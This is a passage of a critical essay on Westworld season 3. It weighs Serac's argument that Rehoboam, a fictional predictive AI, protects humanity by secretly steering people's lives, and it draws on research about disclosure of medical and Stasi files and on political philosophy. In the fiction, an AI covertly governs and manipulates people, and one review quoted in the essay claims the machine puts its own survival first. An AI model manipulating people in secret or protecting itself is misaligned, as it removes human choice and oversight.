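None of these differences was statistically significant. People who learned that they carried ε4 were no worse off, on average, than people who were not told their result, though they were more distressed about the test than people who learned that they did not carry it. High anxiety or depression scores before the test were the strongest predictor of high scores afterwards.

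That result is reassuring about news delivered the way the trial delivered it. The participants volunteered, trained staff explained the results to them in person, and the researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. Dolores released Rehoboam's forecasts without screening anyone. The trial's news was also milder than much of what Rehoboam predicts, because many carriers of ε4 never develop Alzheimer's.

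The predictive test for Huntington's disease is a closer match for a forecast of how someone will die. The disease destroys parts of the brain, usually from middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Nearly everyone with the full form of the mutation will develop the disease if they live long enough. Sandi Wiggins and colleagues (1992) followed 135 Canadians for a year after an early version of the test. The estimated risk went up for 37 of them and down for 58, and 40 got no useful answer. At the end of the year, the people whose estimated risk had gone up were less depressed and had a greater sense of well-being than those with no answer, perhaps because they had been able to make plans. This supports Caleb's view that knowing is better than not knowing, although Wiggins's participants already knew they were at risk and had lived with the uncertainty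 for years.

Serious harm does occur. Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues (1999) gathered reports on 4,527 people tested for Huntington's disease at 100 centres in 21 countries. Just under 1% had a crisis after the test: 5 died by suicide, 21 attempted it and 18 were admitted to psychiatric hospital. All five who died already had signs of the disease, which can itself cause depression, so it isn't clear how much the test contributed. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had such a crisis in the first year, 11 had received bad news.

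A clinic can prepare for a risk of that size because it sees a few patients a week and can phone each of them afterwards. The same rate in a city of four million would mean about 39,000 emergencies. If they all happened within a few days of the release, hospitals couldn't cope.

The people in these studies wanted to know their results, but most people at risk don't. In Britain, Sheharyar Baig and colleagues (2016) estimated that only 17.4% of those with a 50% risk of Huntington's had taken the test over 22 years. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked over 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would like to know about future events in their lives, such as a divorce or the date and cause of their own death. For each of the bad events, between 85% and 90% said no. For pleasant surprises, 40% to 70% preferred not to know, and only about 1% wanted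 to know everything. People may answer differently when the file is already on their phone, but the survey suggests that Jake, who leaves his unread, is more typical than Caleb. The medical studies don't show how people who didn't want to know would have coped with their results, and the release sent forecasts to those people too.

### People who read what the state had done to them

East Germans learned from their Stasi files that somebody had been secretly arranging their lives. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept about 111 kilometres of records. After reunification, a new law gave people the right to see their files, and the first readers saw theirs in January 1992.

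Some of them discovered that the Stasi had used *Zersetzung* (roughly, "decomposition") on them. By the 1970s the government wanted international respectability, and openly arresting dissidents hurt its image, so a 1976 Stasi directive set out quieter methods. Officers spread rumours, forged letters, encouraged jealousy between friends and arranged repeated failures at work to make people lose confidence in themselves. As with Caleb's job interviews, the method worked best when victims saw no pattern and blamed themselves.

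Reading about this later is different from reading a forecast, because a reader can't make a record of the past false by acting differently. The record can still change what he thinks of his own life. Someone who had believed for fifteen years that he was bad at his job could find out that an officer had planned his failures. Some readers were relieved, while others lost people they had trusted. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had become a member of the German parliament, learned that her husband had been informing on her under the code name "Donald", and she divorced him.

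Before the Stasi archive opened, Lothar de Maizière, East Germany's last prime minister, and other opponents warned of murder and revenge, much the same prediction Liam makes on the train. Hundreds of thousands of people applied to see their files in the first year, and millions have done so since, but no wave of revenge killings followed. That counts against the idea that people inevitably turn violent when they learn who has been controlling them.

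The news did harm people, including some who were mentioned in the files but hadn't asked to see them. Gerhard Riege, another member of parliament, killed himself in February 1992 after his contacts with the Stasi in the 1950s became public. Like the therapist, he had to face what other people now knew about him as well as what he knew himself.

Many East Germans have never applied to read their Stasi files. Ralph Hertwig and Dagmar Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why People Choose Deliberate Ignorance in Times of Societal Transformation*, asked some of them why. Many thought the contents no longer mattered, and some feared learning that relatives, friends or colleagues had informed on them. Under German law, they could choose whether to read their files. The archive's staff blacked out private information about other victims before anyone read a file, whereas Dolores sent out Rehoboam's profiles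 uncensored.

The Germans also read their files after the danger had passed. By January 1992 the Stasi had been gone for nearly two years. Readers often waited months for an appointment, and they could go to the courts or newspapers if they wanted to take things further. Dolores's readers learn about Rehoboam while it is still running and Serac still has gunmen in the city. A man who learns that he is being kept out of work now has more reason to break into the headquarters of those responsible than a man who learns that he was kept out of work in 1979.

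## The argument that the hidden order protects humanity

Serac would say that anyone breaking into Incite is about to destroy the only thing keeping him alive. He makes his case for Rehoboam in pieces over several episodes, mostly in speeches to Maeve and in his narration of "Genre" (episode 5). It rests on four premises:

1. Left to itself, humanity will probably destroy itself.
2. Rehoboam's steering prevents this.
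3. Nothing less harmful would prevent it.
4. Survival matters more than the freedom people lose and the harm to outliers.

Serac's argument depends on all four claims, and he talks as though the three factual ones were certain. Someone who finds each of those three 80% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, should think it only about 51% likely that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Paris

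In "The Mother of Exiles" (episode 4), Serac takes Maeve to an expensive restaurant, and she tells him that Paris would have impressed her more. According to Elite Daily's *This 'Westworld' Theory About Paris Could Explain Serac's Mysterious Plan*, he answers that he would have loved to show her the city where he was born, but it has been gone for decades. In a flashback, he is a boy in a field, watching a mushroom cloud where Paris was. The date comes from a trailer for the season, which lists a "Thermonuclear Incident" in October 2025, according to Inverse's *Freeze All Motor Functions*.

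Serac says in "Genre" that everyone who knew him, except his brother Jean Mi, was "gone in an instant". He thought God had abandoned them, and Jean Mi told him that God had never existed. "We needed a god to save us," Serac says in the speech, which Den of Geek prints in full. Barría-Rodríguez lists the accompanying pictures: a bombed city, crowds fighting the police, a violent hurricane and protesters at a burning barricade. Serac had already told Maeve in "The Winter Line" (episode 2) that humanity had mostly been "a miserable little den of thugs" stumbling between catastrophes. He said that he and his brother had changed that, and that "for the first time, history has an author."

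People have known since 1945 that they can destroy a city, and the loss of Paris doesn't prove that they will go on to destroy everything. It also matters who was responsible. Syfy describes the loss as senseless violence, which is how Serac sees it, but TV Obsessive pointed out after episode 5 that the show hadn't explained it, and the trailer calls it an "incident", which could mean an accident. If a warhead went off by mistake, that would be a reason to store warheads more carefully rather than to control people's marriages.

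Serac could reply that the cause hardly matters, because a species with such weapons will sooner or later use them, by accident or on purpose. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, but by the time of the story they have had nuclear weapons for little more than a century, so their long survival isn't very reassuring. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the risk is serious. Serac says that humanity was heading for extinction, and for that stronger claim he relies on his machine.

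### The collapse projection

In "Crisis Theory" (episode 8), Serac tells the captured Caleb to ask Rehoboam what will happen if he uploads Solomon's strategy. Rehoboam predicts mass deaths over the next six to ten years, then population collapse, then the end of humanity in 50 to 125 years, according to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained*, which has the most detailed account. Recaps that seem to disagree mostly give part of this range. Time and TV Obsessive give only the upper limit of 125 years, and CinemaBlend's *How Westworld's Season 3 Finale Ended For All The Characters* rounds it to a century, give or take a few decades.

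Time and TVLine report the end of human civilisation, while Den of Geek reports the end of humanity. The end of civilisation would be terrible, but survivors could rebuild, so it would fall short of the extinction that Serac has been warning about since episode 5.

Den of Geek reads Solomon's "strategy" as the absence of any plan. Rehoboam stops steering people, and they do what they like. On that reading, the projection supports Serac's claim about unsteered humanity, but only for people whom the machine has already steered for years and who lose its guidance during worldwide riots. Similarly, a patient who suddenly stops taking a strong sedative may have seizures even if he would not have had them if he had never taken the drug.

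The bigger difficulty is that the evidence for collapse comes from Rehoboam itself, and people who believe the projection have a reason to keep Rehoboam running and Serac in charge. The projection may still be right, but it makes sense to check it independently, just as a patient might ask a second surgeon about an operation that the first would be paid to perform.

Serac can't provide an independent second opinion because he is repeating what Rehoboam feeds him, as Maeve discovers. The Daily Dot says he has essentially given up control of his own life to act as the machine's human counterpart. This is good evidence that he is sincere, since he accepts for himself much of what he imposes on others.

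Solomon is a slightly better source because it no longer runs much and has less to gain. In "Passed Pawn" (episode 7), it tells Caleb that the world always collapsed in its projections until the outlier programme began. But the same brothers built Solomon and Rehoboam and trained both on the same company's data, so any mistake in the data or the brothers' assumptions would probably appear in both machines.

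Bernard has no stake in Rehoboam. According to Time, he tells Stubbs near the end of the finale that what is about to happen "was always gonna happen" and that the Serac brothers "were just holding it off". His agreement counts for less because viewers don't know what he bases it on. In the same speech, he admits that he misjudged Dolores.

Rehoboam has a record of success in finance. To win over Liam Dempsey Sr., the brothers took $5 million of his money without asking, invested it on the machine's predictions and turned it into $100 million. This was a fair test, because the market produces new prices every day and a bad forecast loses money. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction this way, because it can come true only once and nobody would be left to check it.

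### What Rehoboam got wrong about Charlotte Hale

Viewers can check one of the machine's judgements. In "Decoherence" (episode 6), Serac suspects there is a host in Delos. The Hale copy phones her ex-husband, Jake, and tells him to stay indoors, which Jaworski calls her Achilles' heel in *‘Westworld’ turns the tables on its hosts*. Film Inquiry's *WESTWORLD (S3E6) “Decoherence”* quotes Serac telling her, "The real Charlotte wouldn't have taken time to check on her son." According to Nussbaum's post on Wrong Questions, Serac says Rehoboam's analysis shows Hale would "never" have done this.

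She had done something very similar. "The Absence of Field" (episode 3) opens during the massacre at the park, where the real Hale makes a damaged host record a message for her son. In the longer version later in the episode, transcribed by CBR, Hale tells the boy that she loves him, that she is sorry she hasn't always been there, and that she now realises none of the things she was working for matters. Then she sings him "You Are My Sunshine" in tears. Nussbaum asks whether the contradiction is a plot hole or a sign that Rehoboam's analysis is worthless, and complains that the show never makes this clear.

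Serac's remark may fairly describe Hale's ordinary life. She had neglected her son, as The Ringer (2020) notes, and in the message she admits that she didn't have time to sing to him on the night she left. But the remark was wrong about a day when she expected to die. The machine may also never have had the recording, which was stored inside a host that belonged to Delos, and Serac could use the mistake as another argument for getting Delos's files.

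Serac is right that the woman in front of him is a host, but his assumption that the real Hale would "never" phone home makes him much surer than he should be. Suppose that before the call he thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman is a host, and that a host with the copy's feelings would phone home 90% of the time. If the real Hale would never phone, the call proves that the woman is a host. If the real Hale would phone 1% of the time, the call raises the chance to 91%. If she would phone 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 33%, and the woman is probably human.

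The mistake matters to the larger argument because humanity's survival may depend on what a few people do in an emergency, and Rehoboam has records of countless ordinary days but very few massacres. In 1983 a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of American missiles, correctly judged it to be a false alarm and reported it as one. A system trained on his ordinary working days might not have predicted that. If it had removed him as unreliable, it would have made the world more dangerous.

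### Whether the steering works

Nussbaum raises a simpler objection by asking why a world run by one AI, Rehoboam, to protect humanity from itself still has wars, rampant inequality and people who can't get healthcare. She suggests the show could have answered that an unequal society may be easier to control, or that societies have always sent poor young men to war to use up their capacity for violence.

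Both answers would suit Serac, who has promised survival but never justice. Inequality is therefore a stronger objection to Rehoboam's fairness than to its effectiveness. War is harder for him to explain away. He saw a nuclear explosion destroy his home, so he should fear any war that might spread, yet his system deliberately sends people to war.

Solomon reports that crime fell around the world after the outlier programme began, and that hunger and poverty fell too. If that is true, people in the 2050s are better off than they were, even with the wars that remain. But Solomon is again the only source, and crime can fall for many reasons. Barría-Rodríguez is inconsistent about how much the order achieves. At one point he credits it with a world without poverty, hunger or conflict, in harmony with nature, and at another he says that Serac only stabilises the war of all against all. What appears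 on screen fits the more modest description. Elephants have died out, for instance, and The Ringer jokes that Rehoboam fixed Los Angeles's traffic first. (They may have been beyond saving before anyone switched it on.)

The fact that humanity is still there is weak evidence too. As a rough model, suppose that the risk of collapse is the same every year. If collapse comes after 50 years on average, the annual risk is 2%, and if it comes after 125 years, the risk is 0.8%. The chance of getting through twenty years with no steering at all would then be

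(1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 67%, or (1 − 0.008)²⁰ ≈ 85%

So even if Rehoboam's projection is correct, humanity would probably have survived the years since the Solomon build without any help, and those years don't prove that Serac saved humanity.

Bernard's remark about holding it off suggests that Rehoboam's steering may only delay the end. Den of Geek compares Rehoboam to the Dutch boy with his finger in the dike, and says the water would eventually break through anyway. A delay can still be very valuable. In the same rough model, cutting the annual risk to a tenth would raise the average wait from 50–125 years to 500–1,250 years. Billions of people could live full lives in that time, and some of them might find a permanent solution.

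Nothing in the season suggests that Serac is preparing people to manage without the machine. He wants Delos's data so that he can control them better. If a fault or an attack like Dolores's ever disables Rehoboam, people will have had little practice making their own decisions.

### Whether anything less harmful would do

Nobody in the season tries creating an open institution that uses the same forecasts. It could publish warnings about wars, epidemics and food shortages without revealing anyone's profile or deciding anyone's career. Governments already do some of this without Rehoboam. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, operates openly and sends inspectors to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An agency with Rehoboam's forecasts could concentrate on the few hundred people able to launch a missile, without interfering in Caleb's job applications.

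Serac's claim that disclosure leads to extinction doesn't rule out such an agency, because it concerns a system that had deceived people for years. A stronger argument might be that open institutions are slow and need governments to agree, while one person can set off a bomb. His scene with the president of Brazil in "Genre" seems to support this, since the president doesn't know about a conflict in the north of his country.

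Serac is the reason the president doesn't know about the conflict. According to Westworld Wiki, the president protests that his intelligence service has heard of no such conflict, and Serac replies that the service knows only what he wants it to know. Serac keeps governments ignorant, which makes them look incapable of doing his job. He also has enough power over presidents to push them into disarmament or better inspections, but the season doesn't mention him trying.

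TV Obsessive objects that nobody can objectively know what is best for the entire human race, and that it is hubris to think otherwise. Serac could easily reply that he only needs to know that extinction is bad for everyone, and most people would agree. That reply helps justify a system that stops bombs, but to justify one that also decides who may marry, he would have to show how the marriages lead to the bombs.

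### Survival against freedom

If the factual claims are true, the claim about values is hard to reject. Barría-Rodríguez asks readers whether they would act or let the world collapse if they owned a technology that predicted certain people would cause the collapse. In a population of eight billion, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, while Serac has only thousands of people in storage. Someone who cared only about the number of lives would store them, and many people who also care about rights would make an exception to prevent extinction.

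The same arithmetic can favour Serac's programme even when the evidence is far weaker. If the programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it still saves 8,000 lives on average, perhaps as many as he has frozen. This reasoning could justify almost any atrocity, because anyone can claim a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world and nobody can prove him wrong. A ruler who reasons this way therefore owes people much better evidence than usual, but Serac's evidence comes from a machine that he won't let anyone examine.

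It also matters that people alive now lose their freedom, while most of those who would die at the end of a 125-year decline haven't been born. The unborn still matter, and the mass deaths that Rehoboam projects for the next ten years would kill people already living. They might accept limits on their lives for their own sake or their grandchildren's, but Serac never asks them.

### Rehoboam as a conservative machine

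Barría-Rodríguez treats Serac as a political thinker and finds that Serac's ideas have a long history, but he doesn't ask whether the projection is sound. He argues that the season presents a conservative view of society, in which the forces that pull people apart are stronger than those that hold them together, so order depends on restraint.

Barría-Rodríguez starts with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that when people each follow their own opinion of good and evil, their disagreements lead to hatred, then fighting, and finally war. To escape war, they obey a ruler strong enough to protect them. Barría-Rodríguez sees Rehoboam as an absolute state that covers the whole world and protects people from themselves.

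The comparison with Hobbes explains Serac's fear better than it justifies his rule. Hobbes's subjects know that they have a ruler, and it is hard to see how people could trade obedience for protection without knowing that they are obeying anyone. Barría-Rodríguez partly concedes this when he writes that Rehoboam doesn't demand obedience as a one-party state would. Hobbes also held that people accept a ruler in order to stay alive, so they can't give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill or imprison them. By that standard, Jean Mi and the others in storage would be entitled to fight back.

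Edmund Burke was an Irish-born politician whose *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) became a founding text of conservatism. He believed that people are fit for liberty in proportion to their willingness to put moral chains on their own appetites. He argued that society needs a power to control will and appetite, so when people do not restrain themselves, something outside them must. Barría-Rodríguez sees Rehoboam as that outside power.

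Burke's principle would give more liberty to people who control themselves. Rehoboam steers everyone, and the people it rewards with good careers haven't chosen them any more freely than Caleb chose his. Burke also trusted laws, churches and customs that had grown up over generations, whereas two brothers designed Rehoboam from scratch less than twenty years before Dolores attacks it. Barría-Rodríguez imagines a conservative of the 2050s defending its hierarchy in Burke's manner, as accumulated experience that nobody should destroy, but Burke would more likely have seen the brothers as the kind of people he was writing against.

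The reading's boldest claim is that Rehoboam is a permanent counter-revolution. In this account, conservatism is a response to shock. Burke had lived through the Gordon Riots, the anti-Catholic violence in London in 1780, before he wrote about France, and Serac had seen Paris destroyed. Joseph de Maistre, a royalist from Savoy, wanted the counter-revolution in France to restore calm and the monarchy without becoming a revolution in the opposite direction. Serac's version can never finish, because new outliers keep appearing and Rehoboam has to suppress the revolutions any of them might start.

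Barría-Rodríguez also compares Serac to Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian statesman who tried to keep revolution out of Europe after Napoleon. Metternich opposed revolutions because they were disastrous, whereas Burke thought them immoral. This comparison fits best, since Serac often calls outliers dangerous but rarely calls them wicked. The comparison with James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, is weaker. Madison wanted competing interests to hold each other in check, and Barría-Rodríguez finds the same idea in Serac's use of outliers to catch outliers. But Madison's checks also applied to the government, while nobody can check Serac.

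Barría-Rodríguez acknowledges the main difficulty with this argument, which is that conservatives since Burke have rejected the idea that reason can build a society from above according to one supreme plan. Rehoboam is an extreme case of such a plan. The English philosopher Roger Scruton used the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that a society can advance towards its goals by following a common plan under a central authority. Knowledge is spread among millions of people, and no single mind can possess all of it.

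He answers that Rehoboam only partly fits Scruton's description, because it works in the shadows and never quite becomes a central authority. This is unconvincing, because Rehoboam still plans people's lives even if it does so in secret. Serac could argue more convincingly that Rehoboam collects the scattered knowledge that no human planner could. It does know what people have bought, said and earned, but it can't collect knowledge that people would gain only by trying something, such as how well Caleb would have done in a better job.

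Michael Oakeshott, another English philosopher, fits the argument even less well. Barría-Rodríguez quotes his description of the person suited to conservative government, who has work to do and doesn't need others to inflame his dreams of a better world. Barría-Rodríguez identifies this person with the half of humanity that Rehoboam rewards. Yet in the same passage Oakeshott praises rule that imposes order without directing what people do, whereas Rehoboam directs what everyone does.

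The article is more persuasive when it argues that Serac is not a utopian. He only wants the world to continue to exist, and doesn't promise to rid it of classes, rivalry or suffering. This is a modest aim that reflects conservative fears, but he pursues it through the kind of total plan that conservatives have attacked for two centuries.

### Whether the finale proves him right

Barría-Rodríguez concludes that without paternalism, "visible or invisible", humanity would head straight for collapse, and that the finale confirms this when Rehoboam erases itself. The finale gives his view some support, since Rehoboam projects the end of civilisation, Bernard agrees that it is coming, and Los Angeles is on fire.

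None of them confirms Serac's prediction. The fires began while Rehoboam was still running, so they can't show what happens without it. The projection describes a decline of 50 years or more, but the episode ends on the night the machine shuts down. To confirm the prediction, the story would have to follow humanity without Rehoboam for decades and show that its own conflicts destroyed it. The fourth season reaches the end of the world, but SFRA Review's *Review of Westworld, season 4* (2023) attributes it to a war between hosts and humans, which isn't what Serac predicted.

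Barría-Rodríguez also concedes more than seems intended with the words "visible or invisible." Visible paternalism includes seat-belt laws, compulsory schooling and bans on dangerous drugs, which parliaments debate and voters can repeal. Perhaps humanity couldn't survive without some rules like these. Hobbes would then be right that people need a government, but it wouldn't follow that they need a secret one.

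## Whether the show presents the order as a cage

In its review of the finale, Doux Reviews writes that Dolores has released humanity from its "gilded cage". In season 2, according to *Subverting or Reasserting?* (Sebastián-Martín, 2021), she had already scorned the Sublime, a digital refuge for hosts like her, as a gilded cage designed to make them harmless.

A cage here means a set of limits that someone else places on a person's life and that she can't see, contest or leave, even if they are well meant. Bad weather doesn't qualify because nobody sets it, and neither does a speed limit, because drivers can see and contest it. Before the release, Rehoboam's limits fully fit this definition. Afterwards people can see some of them, but they still can't appeal against a profile or live outside the system until Rehoboam shuts down three episodes later.

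The show could consistently present the order as both a cage and a protection. Przewalski's horse, for example, died out in the wild in the twentieth century but survived because zoos had some. Serac could accept the word "cage" and answer that the people inside are alive because of it. Viewers who decide that the order is a cage therefore still have to address his argument about extinction.

### A happy life under a master

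The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has the most useful theory of this kind of unfreedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of a master. A person has a master if somebody can interfere in her choices as he pleases without answering to her, even if he never does. A slave with a gentle owner is therefore still unfree. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do nearly everything she wants, but the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her whenever he likes, so she depends on his goodwill.

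Isaiah Berlin's older view, in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), is that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Caleb is unfree on either account, because employers have turned him away from better jobs. Someone who is happy in a planned life would be a better test of the two accounts. The season doesn't show such a character in any detail, so a hypothetical woman called Marta, who wanted to be a marine biologist, can serve as the example. Rehoboam forecast that she would be good at it and cause no trouble, so she got the scholarship, the job and an introduction to the man she married, and nobody has ever blocked anything she tried to do.

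Berlin wouldn't necessarily call Marta free, because he thought that options a person doesn't want also count. If the machine would have stopped her from emigrating, she has lost some freedom even if she never wanted to go. He and Pettit disagree only if the machine would let her do anything at all. Berlin would then have to call her free, but Pettit wouldn't, because everything she has depends on a forecast staying favourable. If she started asking at forty why a colleague had disappeared, the forecast might change, and her career might change as a result.

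Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, imagines a gentle giant who could bully a whole village but prefers to live alone in the hills. If there is no chance that he will come down, it is hard to say what freedom the villagers have lost. This is a good objection to Pettit, but it doesn't help Serac, because Rehoboam interferes with people every day. It has left Marta alone only because she happens to want what it has planned for her.

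A defender of Serac could also reply that Marta might choose the same life if she knew everything. She might, and people do sometimes ask others to control them, as a gambler does when he asks a casino to ban him. But nobody asked Marta, and her happiness doesn't show that she would have agreed, because she thinks she made her life herself. Her good life in a cage may well be better than a short life outside one, and Pettit's theory is compatible with that. But the theory does imply that her happiness is no evidence that she is free.

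### The hosts' loops

In a video for Variety before the season began, Nolan and Lisa Joy explained that people's lives in the show's future are not very different from the hosts', according to Gizmodo's *Westworld‘s Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season*. The show makes this comparison on screen through the word "loop", which encourages viewers to feel about Caleb's life what they learned over two seasons to feel about Dolores's.

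Most people in the show are only partly like hosts. GameSpot's *HBO Westworld Season 3 Ending* describes humans as secretly "scripted" and then adds "or at least gently course-corrected", which is more accurate. Delos's writers wrote Dolores's sentences, whereas Rehoboam leaves most people's memories and conversations alone and influences what they are able to get. Reconditioned outliers like Caleb are much closer to hosts. Nussbaum thinks the parallel between humans and hosts is, on paper, a brilliant extension of the show's founding idea that hosts differ from humans mainly in that somebody profits from treating them as disposable.

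Dolores draws the parallel herself in "Crisis Theory" (episode 8), when she tells Caleb that the people who built both their worlds were wrong to assume that humans have no free will. "Free will does exist, Caleb. It's just f***ing hard," she says, as quoted in Film Inquiry's *WESTWORLD (S3E8) "Crisis Theory"*. The review describes the talk of free will as perfunctory by now, and free will also doesn't determine whether the order is a cage. That depends on who controls the options a person can choose from, not on whether her choices are really her own. A prisoner may have free will, and even if nobody had it, having a master would still be different from not having one.

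### The voice in Serac's ear

The finale's clearest image of control is Serac's own obedience to Rehoboam. He is holding Dolores and Caleb at Incite when Maeve, who can pick up machine signals, hears Rehoboam talking to him. According to Westworld Wiki, she works out what he is about to say and challenges him. In Heavy's (2020) recap, written during the broadcast, the machine tells her, "I guide them all." Serac explains that he has lived in chaos and now chooses to listen and obey. When Maeve turns to go, he shows her the device that can freeze her body and says she can spend eternity in a place of her choosing or of his.

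Serac isn't in a cage by the definition above, because he knows about the earpiece, agreed to it and could presumably take it out. Unlike the people he rules, he chose to obey the system. Doux Reviews therefore overstates the case when it takes the scene as proof that Dolores was right, on the grounds that even the man at the top is a slave to the system.

The scene damages his order in another way. He had boasted to Maeve in episode 2 that history had an author at last, and she could reasonably have thought he meant a person. People who live under an ordinary tyrant can hope to persuade him, or at least to outlive him. Under Rehoboam there is nobody to persuade, because the only man with access to it has stopped forming opinions of his own. (This may be why The Arts Desk wasn't sure whom or what the season's revolution was against.)

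The same review by Doux Reviews claims that the machine evidently cares more about removing threats to itself than about helping humanity. The ending counts against this, because it shows Rehoboam as a powerful tool that obeys whoever controls it. Once Caleb has control, he tells Rehoboam to erase itself and it does, while Serac begs it to answer him. A machine that put its own survival first would surely have resisted, unless Solomon's program had removed its ability to.

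According to Heavy, Serac replies to Maeve that she has no free will either, because of her daughter. He has a point, since a Delos writer invented the daughter and Maeve's love for her. But Maeve has known that for two seasons and still wants to find the girl. Her love affects what she wants, whereas the device in Serac's hand stops her from acting on it. Serac is also badly placed to complain that her love controls her, since he has spent the season exploiting it to make her work for him.

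### Why Dolores chose Caleb

Caleb believes that Dolores picked him because he is good at violence. At the end of the finale, Maeve tells him that Dolores picked him for his capacity to choose.

The evidence is a memory from Caleb's time as a soldier. The US Army trained its troops in Park Five, an unbranded Delos park where they practised combat with hosts as live targets. Nolan said in TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* that such lifelike hosts would have obvious military uses and that Delos would need a steadier income than tourism. After one exercise, Caleb's squad was about to rape a group of female hosts that included Dolores. The episode first lets viewers suspect that he took part, but a later flashback reveals that he stopped the others before they began, telling them that they were better than the rich men who visited the parks.

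Faucheux complains that Caleb's heroism rests entirely on his not having abused his power over the hosts, and finds it weak compared with what the hosts do. Doux Reviews admits that the scene looks absurd out of context, because it seems to suggest that declining to commit a gang rape qualifies a man to lead the human race. But it defends the scene because Caleb thought the hosts were only machines and knew that nobody would punish him, so his only reason to refuse was that it seemed wrong to him.

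Both are right. The standard is very low, but the rest of the squad didn't meet it. A man who will contradict his friends when he has nothing to gain is a sensible choice for someone who expects to put him under pressure. But the scene doesn't prove that Caleb is free in any deep sense. Someone who knew him well might have predicted his refusal, and it would still have been his own.

The Park Five scene does illustrate Pettit's point, though probably not on purpose. Caleb was a kind master to the hosts for a few minutes that night, but his protection didn't make them any freer, because the next squad could do as it liked. The show clearly doesn't present his decency as an excuse for Park Five. By the same reasoning, Serac's good intentions wouldn't excuse Rehoboam, even if viewers believed in all of them.

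### The order to erase

Caleb hears the case against his command before he gives it. Serac has Rehoboam recite its collapse projection, and Caleb, horrified, asks Dolores why she wanted this, but she can't speak. By the time he decides, her mind is gone and nobody is threatening him. According to Heavy, his reason is that Dolores gave him a choice and "the rest of the world deserves one too".

Caleb doesn't give the rest of the world a choice that night. If four people in ten would have kept Rehoboam after hearing the projection, he has overruled them, much as Serac had overruled everybody else. For about a minute he has power over the whole human race. He could have told the machine to stop steering people, publish its projection and wait for instructions while governments or voters decided what to do with it.

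In his defence, the building's guards were dead, people were rioting across the city, and anyone who arrived next could have taken the machine from him. Destroying it was the only use of his power that nobody could turn into a new tyranny. It was also less final than it looks, because the projection puts humanity's end at least fifty years away. That leaves time to build an open forecasting system if people want one, though not soon enough to help those who would die in the first decade.

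Nussbaum instead complains that Caleb's choice feels weightless. She compares it to the end of *Deus Ex*, a computer game from 2000 in which the player also decides what kind of power will govern the world. She thinks the game's ending felt earned because its hero had been through so much to get there. Caleb only does what the plot requires, so safety and freedom "feel equally meaningless".

The show develops the case against the order more fully than the case for it. Viewers spend eight episodes with a man whom the system has ruined. The case for safety gets a mushroom cloud, some speeches and a read-out, but no character like Marta, who has something to lose when the machine shuts down. The order looks like a cage partly because the show leaves out the people who were comfortable in it.

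### How Dolores steered him

In the finale, Dolores admits that she arranged her seemingly accidental meeting with Caleb under the overpass. She had known about him since Park Five, so, according to Doux Reviews, she had his life story all along and knew how to steer him at every turn. The virtual assistant that guides him through Los Angeles uncomfortably resembles Serac's earpiece. Entertainment Tonight's *'Westworld' Cast on the Season 3 Finale 'Cliffhanger' (Exclusive)* cites Bernard's conclusion that Caleb was himself Dolores's grand plan, rather than someone there to help with it.

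Sebastián-Martín noticed a similar problem in season 1. The hosts' uprising looks like their own achievement until viewers learn that Ford, their maker, recoded them and planned it as his last story. He concludes that the series makes revolution look like a fantasy, out of reach unless someone at the very top consents. The human revolution in season 3 follows the same pattern, with Dolores in Ford's place.

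By the definition of a cage, Dolores's treatment of Caleb starts badly and improves. For seven episodes he can't see what she is doing. Then, in a Los Angeles storage unit before the final attack, she tells him about the park, explains why she chose him and says that he can decide whether to free everybody. Rehoboam never told anyone anything like this. Caleb would have found it hard to walk away because Serac's people were looking for him, but nothing suggests that Dolores would have stopped him.

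Dolores had also picked Caleb as someone likely to say yes. A lawyer who gets a sympathetic juror onto a jury makes the verdict she wants more likely without dictating it, and the other side would be entitled to object. Dolores did much the same with a decision that affected eight billion people. Caleb's choice is therefore poor evidence of what humanity wanted, even if it was a real choice for him.

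Dolores seems to know that she shouldn't have too much power. In her last memory she admits to Maeve that she was torn between annihilating humans and tearing down their world so that a free one could replace it. She also says she couldn't trust herself with the key to the Sublime, so she gave it to somebody else. Serac never says anything like that about Rehoboam.

### The burning city

Caleb and Maeve then walk outside and listen to the sirens and explosions. Bernard still expects the collapse, and nobody in the episode refutes the projection. The episode doesn't end with anyone glad to be free, as a simple story about escaping from a cage would.

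Maeve's last words to Caleb sound hopeful. She tells him that this is the new world, and in it "you can be whoever the f**k you want." Sebastián-Martín identifies this as the line she used on customers in the saloon in season 1. A Delos employee wrote it to sell visitors a fantasy of freedom inside a park where every host was on a loop. Maeve may have made the words her own by now, as she did with her love for her daughter, or the writers may be hinting that people have heard such promises before. The scene supports either reading, and the Pink Floyd song that plays over it, "Brain Damage", isn't very celebratory.

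The fires can be read as a sign of resistance rather than a forecast of doom. The 2019 and 2020 protests in Hong Kong inspired the episode's riots, and many viewers would have seen those protesters as people resisting a government that watched them. There is also a less serious explanation, since Nolan told Entertainment Tonight that he wanted to blow viewers' minds and blow up a lot of other things too.

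### What the makers said

Before the season, Nolan gave an interview, Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*, which ran under the headline "Season 3 is a warning to humanity". The word "warning" comes from the headline, but Nolan does say that "we're clearly on a very dangerous path" and that the show explores where that path leads in thirty years. He says the new world doesn't look like a dystopia at first but has plenty of dystopia under the surface.

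Nolan worries about services that recommend only more of what a person already likes, until she never meets an unfamiliar film or opinion. He also describes news platforms that take no responsibility for whether the news is true. Neither example involves a secret ruler. He says the companies aim to chart a course through the chaos of life, which he calls "obviously a good thing in many ways" but a little frightening. (Liam uses almost the same phrase when he shows Dolores the sphere.) Nolan thinks people aren't terrified yet only because the technology doesn't work very well.

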